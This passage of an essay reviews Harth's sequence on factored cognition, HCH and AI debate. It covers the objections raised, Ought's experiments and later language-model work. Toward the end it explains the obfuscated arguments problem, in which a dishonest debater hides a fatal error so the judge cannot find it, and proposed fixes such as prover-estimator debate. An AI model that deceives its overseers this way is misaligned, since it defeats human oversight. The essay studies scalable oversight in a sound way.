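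Harth again relied on introspection. He had written early drafts on subproblems that seemed sensible, and learned that they were poor choices only by writing the drafts. He also noticed that when he was stuck, he wanted a new angle on the problem, not the solution to a subproblem he already had. He argued that people would never get stuck if they could always find a useful subproblem within a fixed time, and speculated that finding the decomposition might be most of the work of solving a problem. These observations make it plausible that one person needs to alternate, but they are weaker evidence about an HCH tree, where a stuck human can show the problem to many copies who haven't yet settled on an approach.

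Strong HCH would help with the missing context, because H could go back to the helper who knew about the second question. Harth came to think he should have focused more on strong HCH, but he didn't expect it to solve the other problems. Each copy would still have limited time and need to explain herself in text and learn skills from scratch. He tentatively concluded that HCH would not be superintelligent without brute force, and he accompanied this conclusion with an 85% forecast about Ought's experiments.

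### Thoughts that interrupt

Steven Byrnes, who writes about the brain and AI, had a similar doubt for a different reason. He described a person's understanding as many small processes running in parallel, most of which do nothing until they are relevant. For example, a programmer can rely on the rule that Python code runs the same on Windows and Mac, because other processes become active when there may be an exception, such as a file path or a call to a system library.

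Byrnes compared this to a team meeting where someone sits quietly until a colleague suggests an idea, then speaks up because he tried it last week and it didn't work. In factored cognition, Byrnes said, people present a report and leave, so they aren't there when what they know becomes relevant. He was cautiously pessimistic about how much anyone could figure out this way.

Harth replied that he had reached similar conclusions in a later post, but added that a problem isn't necessarily unsolvable. Byrnes agreed. After reading more of Byrnes's work, Harth said it fitted both his sequence and his experience of waiting for the right explanation to appear. He welcomed it as indirect support from neuroscience, but noted that Byrnes had chosen among theories still in dispute.

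The objection applies more between copies than within them. Each copy is a whole person, so for her hour she has all her usual mental processes ready to interrupt. But she can't notice when another copy is about to make a mistake she could prevent. Strong HCH only partly fixes this, because another copy can call her back but must first realise that she is needed. A copy could routinely ask others to look for exceptions, but each request would take time and she would have to explain the context. Byrnes gave a good reason to expect losses from splitting up thought, but neither he nor Harth could say how large they would be.

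### Brute force

Shah disagreed about the rule against brute force. Without that rule, HCH is extremely powerful in principle. *Weak HCH accesses EXP* proves that weak HCH can solve any problem in EXP, the class of yes-or-no problems a computer can solve in at most 2^p(n) steps, where n is the length of the input and p is some polynomial.

In the proof, the humans simulate a computer that reads and writes symbols on a long tape. To work out the computer's state after a million steps, a human asks one copy of herself for the computer's state after 999,999 steps and the symbol it is reading, and asks two others for the neighbouring symbols. She then looks up the computer's next move. Each job is tiny, but the number of copies more than doubles with every step simulated. Strong HCH can solve any yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve. The humans need no insight as long as they start with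 a program that solves the problem, which can be an exhaustive search.

Shah agreed with most of Harth's conceptual points but wasn't convinced that HCH would fall short of superintelligence. He pointed out that iterated amplification is meant to approximate a massive tree, perhaps with 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) humans. He didn't expect the reasoning in such a tree, or even in one with a billion humans, to look like one person's thinking, and he thought methods closer to brute force would become much more feasible.

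A tree in which each human consults two copies reaches that size at a depth of 99. Each round of amplification adds one level, so training would take 99 rounds if distillation were perfect. Shah guessed that imperfect distillation might require 100 times as many rounds, which still seemed reasonable to him.

This shows that the number of training rounds needn't rule out an enormous tree. Harth's objection is that the trained model has to answer quickly, so it can't do the work of 10³⁰ people unless it finds a shortcut. The permutation task that Christiano and colleagues used has one, repeated halving, but no comparable shortcut is known for playing chess perfectly.

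Even the full tree would need some guidance about where to look. Suppose an answer's explanation consists of ten statements from a list of 10,000 candidates. There are about 2.7 × 10³³ possible combinations. If each of the 2¹⁰⁰ humans checked a hundred of them, they would cover less than 5%. But if the humans could first rule out 90% of the candidates, only about 2.6 × 10²³ combinations would remain, and the tree could check them all. Moderately good judgment combined with a huge search could therefore achieve much more than Harth suggested when he pictured H working through 60 questions, provided that a trained model could learn to imitate the search. Neither Harth nor Shah had evidence about how often a model could learn to do so.

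## How was the sequence received, and how have its forecasts fared?

The sequence drew few comments, but the readers who assessed it mostly liked it. Harth's most specific forecast was that Ought would not manage a particular demonstration. That forecast has held so far, although Ought doesn't list any attempt at the demonstration. His forecasts about debate have not yet been settled.

### Reception

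Shah gave the sequence its most thorough outside review in a summary for the Alignment Newsletter. He was glad to see more analysis of what it would take for amplification and debate to work, and he agreed with most of it, but not with the rule against brute force.

Harth called Shah's summary accurate but asked for two changes. Shah had written that the judge decides whether the final statement is true or not, which obscured the rule that being unsure counts as failure. Harth also wanted readers to know that he had ended up moderately optimistic about debate. He said he could easily imagine having found reasons for pessimism, so not finding any was some evidence for optimism. Shah made both changes.

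The introductory guide, which Harth wrote partly to advertise the sequence, was the most popular part. On the forum's *Factored Cognition* page it has 76 points, a score based on readers' votes, and 15 comments. The other seven posts have between 17 and 35 points. The last one, which contains the main argument against HCH and all the forecasts, has 17 points and no comments. One reader who had read or skimmed every explanation of amplification that the guide listed thought Harth's was the best. Another recommended it but wanted an explanation of why debate lets a human supervise harder questions, which Harth agreed to add.

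Later writing on the subject shows little sign of Harth's influence. adamShimi's *Epistemology of HCH* (2021) refers to "the different Factored Cognition hypotheses", which fits Harth's view that there is more than one. But it doesn't name him, and he wasn't the only person to make that distinction.

### Strong and weak versions

Shah made nearly the same distinction in the discussion under Abram Demski's *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* (late December 2020). In Shah's strong version of the hypothesis, a human can either answer any question directly or split it into subquestions and combine the answers correctly. In his weak version, a suitable tree of questions exists, and the human only has to be able to check the answers at the bottom and each combination further up. HCH and amplification need the strong version, while debate needs the weak one and debaters capable enough to find the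 tree. Shah's comment doesn't mention Harth, who had begun publishing his formal model a month earlier.

Unlike Harth's hypothesis for Ideal Debate, Shah's weak version requires that the human never accept a wrong answer when the subanswers are right. Shah also wants the human to check every combination directly, while Harth lets the first agent explain a difficult implication in further steps. Harth's version therefore covers more arguments but offers less protection against lies.

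Demski wanted to justify debate without either version. He assumed that every bad argument has a "defeater", an explanation the human can follow of what is wrong with it, and that every bad defeater has a defeater too. In his example, a human asks what to do with a $100 bill. One AI suggests buying a kitten. The other objects that the human may have to move to a flat that doesn't allow pets, and the first replies that a friend would take the kitten. The human judges each reply as it comes. An agent gains one point for defeating an argument and loses two when its argument is defeated, so an agent that expects an honest rebuttal does better by conceding.

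If dishonest replies can also defeat honest ones, the agents could argue forever, with nothing in the game to separate truth from lies. Shah argued in the discussion that no scoring rule could then make honesty the only stable strategy. Demski accepted this but hoped that honest objections would be easier to find during training. Demski's approach doesn't need a tree of questions, but like Harth's, it depends on how easily a clever liar can fool the judge.

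### Ought's relay experiment

Harth was 85% confident that Ought would not demonstrate a structure like strong HCH doing something roughly equivalent to solving the hardest exercise in a textbook. The people in the structure would have to be new to the material and spend at most 30 minutes each. He would have said 50 to 60% before writing the sequence. He had no inside knowledge, but he had read Ought's published work, which included two experiments with people.

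Ought (2018) started the first, Relay, as a short project alongside Mosaic, its software for trees of questions. Relay let people split up problems however they liked. *Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020) reports that 103 volunteer programmers worked on 40 puzzles from Project Euler, a website of mathematical programming problems, between September and November 2018. Each player had ten minutes with the puzzle, the shared notes and the code, and then handed over to someone who hadn't seen any of it. The players solved four of the 40 puzzles.

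This came close to testing the previous section's idea that a chain of short-lived humans could think for a long time by leaving notes. The notes were often the problem. One player described opening a ten-page document with no clear next step and spending all ten minutes reading it. On the longest chain, 41 players worked for almost seven hours in total, and a mistake in one line of code was still there at the end because nobody had time to find it.

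Progress was better when someone had left a self-contained task. For example, the same player could write a fast test for whether a number is prime without understanding the rest of the puzzle.

The score of four out of 40 makes the players' performance look worse than it was. They spent 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per puzzle, and Goldhaber and Evans estimated that one person working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes. Many chains therefore stopped when a lone programmer might still have been working. On one puzzle, the players' answer was off by only 0.00000001. Goldhaber later said that he hadn't learned much from the experiment about the larger question, because he couldn't tell whether the puzzles, the teams or the software were to blame for the low score.

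### Judging arguments one step at a time

Ought's other experiment was about checking arguments. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false. The expert then supported the claim with subclaims and short quotations, and a second expert added quotations as rebuttals. Each judge saw only one step of the argument and estimated how likely that step was to hold. Ought counted a claim as accepted only if every step passed.

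Ought compared arguments of three depths. At depth 0 the judges saw only the claim, at depth 1 they also saw quotations, and at depth 2 the expert put subclaims between the claim and the quotations.

| Depth | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Correct verdicts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| 1 | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| 2 | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

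Showing the evidence helped. At depth 2 the judges accepted only one false claim, but they also rejected more than half of the true ones. The results couldn't establish whether depth 2 was better than depth 1. Ought chose the rule for combining the judges' estimates after seeing the data. With another rule, based on the median judge and a 75% threshold, the share of correct verdicts at depth 2 fell to 55%, hardly better than guessing.

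Some of the mistakes came from missing context. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats", but the reviewer was insulting immature adults. Readers of the full review could work this out, but no short quotation made it clear.

In another case, the subclaims showed that a reviewer was glad a banned film was spreading. The main claim was that the reviewer was glad the film's political message was spreading. The judges didn't notice that this didn't follow from the subclaims.

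That mistake matters for debate, where the judge may have to check this kind of implication. The experiment has less to do with Harth's doubts about HCH, because experts who had read the whole review built the arguments.

### Did the forecast come true?

Neither experiment was an attempt at what Harth had in mind. Relay used a single chain of players who all saw the whole problem, and in the other experiment people had to check arguments rather than find them. Both experiments also ended before he made his forecast.

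The list of work on Ought's *Factored Cognition* page goes from the argument experiment in January 2020 to two projects from September 2022, a software library for programs that combine many calls to a language model and a tutorial on writing them. By then Ought was splitting up work for models instead of volunteers. The tutorial's chapter on *Factored Cognition* presents the idea as a way to make a language model's reasoning explicit so that people can supervise it more easily.

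The forecast, as worded, has been right so far. That would be much stronger evidence for Harth's view if Ought had tried the textbook exercise and failed.

Shah agreed that amplification could work even if nobody ever managed such a demonstration. He didn't expect a small number of people to solve hard textbook exercises without additional tricks, and he didn't think Ought expected it either. Ought had discussed reaching larger trees by automating some of the splitting or reusing earlier answers. Shah thought Ought chose tasks where success would support a case for safety, even if failure wouldn't refute factored cognition. Since Shah and Harth both expected no demonstration, its absence is only weak evidence for either of them. A success would have been much stronger evidence, and Harth said it would mean he was wrong.

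### Wentworth's objection

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thought the relay had already settled the matter. In August 2022 he published a deliberately one-sided attack on splitting problems as a route to alignment. He compared HCH to an infinite bureaucracy and argued that anyone who had worked at a company with more than a dozen people would know how badly humans divide up mental work. His attack drew 53 comments.

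A participant had told Wentworth that the relay's notes were mostly useless, and that eventually one person would ignore them and solve the whole puzzle in a single turn. Wentworth thought this basically matched the official account, but Goldhaber and Evans also describe puzzles on which players built on each other's work. He also remembered hearing about the experiment in the summer of 2019, before it took place. Relay had ended in November 2018, so either his memory was wrong or he had heard about a different experiment.

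Wentworth's examples from ordinary work are more persuasive. In one, a business owner knows what a contract should achieve and a lawyer knows contract law. Wentworth expected that an owner who was also an expert in contracts would write a better contract than the two of them could together.

A commenter who had worked on engineering teams made the similar point that the best solution to a problem with a laser is sometimes a different algorithm, and that people rarely notice this unless one of them understands both lasers and algorithms. This is a workplace example of what Harth called the translation problem.

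Another forum member, Wei Dai, replied that companies suffer because people have different interests, which copies of one person wouldn't have. Wentworth answered that he had seen plenty of coordination problems at startups of about 20 people who broadly wanted the same thing. He added that in a huge tree the most persuasive messages would travel upwards, whether or not they were correct.

Shah expected a team of copies of himself to do much better than he would alone if they had time to learn and improve a way of working together. In weak HCH each copy starts fresh, so the copies would have to get that experience from written instructions.

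Wentworth was just as dismissive of debate, which he compared to an extremely long jury trial. Here Harth disagreed with him.

### The forecasts about debate

Harth gave debate about an 80% chance of not failing for fundamental reasons, meaning problems with Ideal Debate. He admitted this number was inflated, because practical problems might defeat debate before anyone found out whether the ideal form worked. He put the chance that Ideal Debate itself works at perhaps 60%, an estimate nobody can test.

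A practical problem with debate had disheartened Harth. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) reported on trials with human debaters and judges. They fixed several weaknesses in the rules but found that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. They had no solution to this obfuscated arguments problem and thought it might limit amplification as well.

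For example, suppose the first agent claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is really the product of two large primes. The second agent knows the claim is false, because quick tests can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors. The first agent explains its claim by saying that there is no factor in the lower half of the possible range and none in the upper half. At least one of these statements is false, but the second agent can't tell which without knowing roughly where a factor is, and that can be enormously harder to find out. If it challenges a true statement, it will lose. Even if its first guess is right, it faces about a thousand such choices before the range shrinks to a single number.

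With freer rules, the second agent could show the judge the quick test. The problem is more serious when the honest side has no such test. The judge also can't reject every long argument whose steps nobody can fully check, because some are sound.

None of this contradicts Harth's theorem, which assumes a second agent that always finds the worst part of an explanation. He therefore counted the problem as practical. But this makes his 80% forecast hard to prove wrong. If debate failed because liars could hide their errors from every opponent anyone could train, the failure would not count against the forecast, although people who had hoped to use debate might well call it fundamental.

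Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, proposed a way around the problem. One agent, the prover, splits its claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, gives each a probability and doesn't have to pick one to attack. The prover then chooses an estimate to dispute, says whether it is too high or too low, and the process repeats on that smaller claim. In the example with the 600-digit number, the estimator could divide its doubt between the two halves. A prover who also doesn't know where the factor is would find it hard to show that the estimates are wrong.

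"Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate" proved that, under certain conditions, an honest agent can win with about as much computation as its opponent uses. The main condition is stability, which roughly means that small errors in the probabilities of the parts don't change the verdict on the whole. The result is favorable to Harth's forecast because it removes the need for a perfect opponent. But like his theorem, it doesn't establish which real questions meet the condition.

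### Splitting up work among language models

Researchers can use language models to test splitting on a larger scale than Ought could reach with volunteers. EleutherAI, an open research group, ran an early test of factored cognition by giving the model GPT-3 arithmetic problems with nested brackets. At one level of nesting, GPT-3 got 66% right when it worked in steps and 15% when it answered directly. At three levels, it got 17% and under 2%. Splitting helped every time, but accuracy fell quickly with depth because one wrong step makes the final answer wrong.

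Meyerson and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, showed that this kind of error needn't be fatal. They used a 20-disc Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs, which takes at least 1,048,575 moves. Each call to a language model handled only one move, several calls voted on each move, and the system made every move correctly. But the researchers had told the models which strategy to follow. In Harth's terms, the models had a decomposition oracle. The result therefore supports his view that small steps can achieve a great deal once someone has found the right split, but it doesn't address his doubt about who finds it.

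*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2025) compared teams of language-model agents with single agents that had the same tools and could read and write a similar amount of text. On financial analysis, where agents can look into different questions at the same time, a team with a central coordinator did about 81% better than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step depends on the ones before it, every kind of team did 39 to 70% worse than a single agent.

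Harth's alternating problem would lead us to expect this pattern, which also fits the example of choosing a house, where many copies can do research at once. But language models already know most textbook subjects and can read ten pages of notes in seconds, so the result is weak evidence about whether a person could learn linear algebra in an hour. The equal budgets also put the teams at a disadvantage that HCH wouldn't have, because the human at the top of an HCH tree gets her helpers' work in addition to her own hour. A team could therefore lose Kim's comparison and still achieve more than the human could alone.
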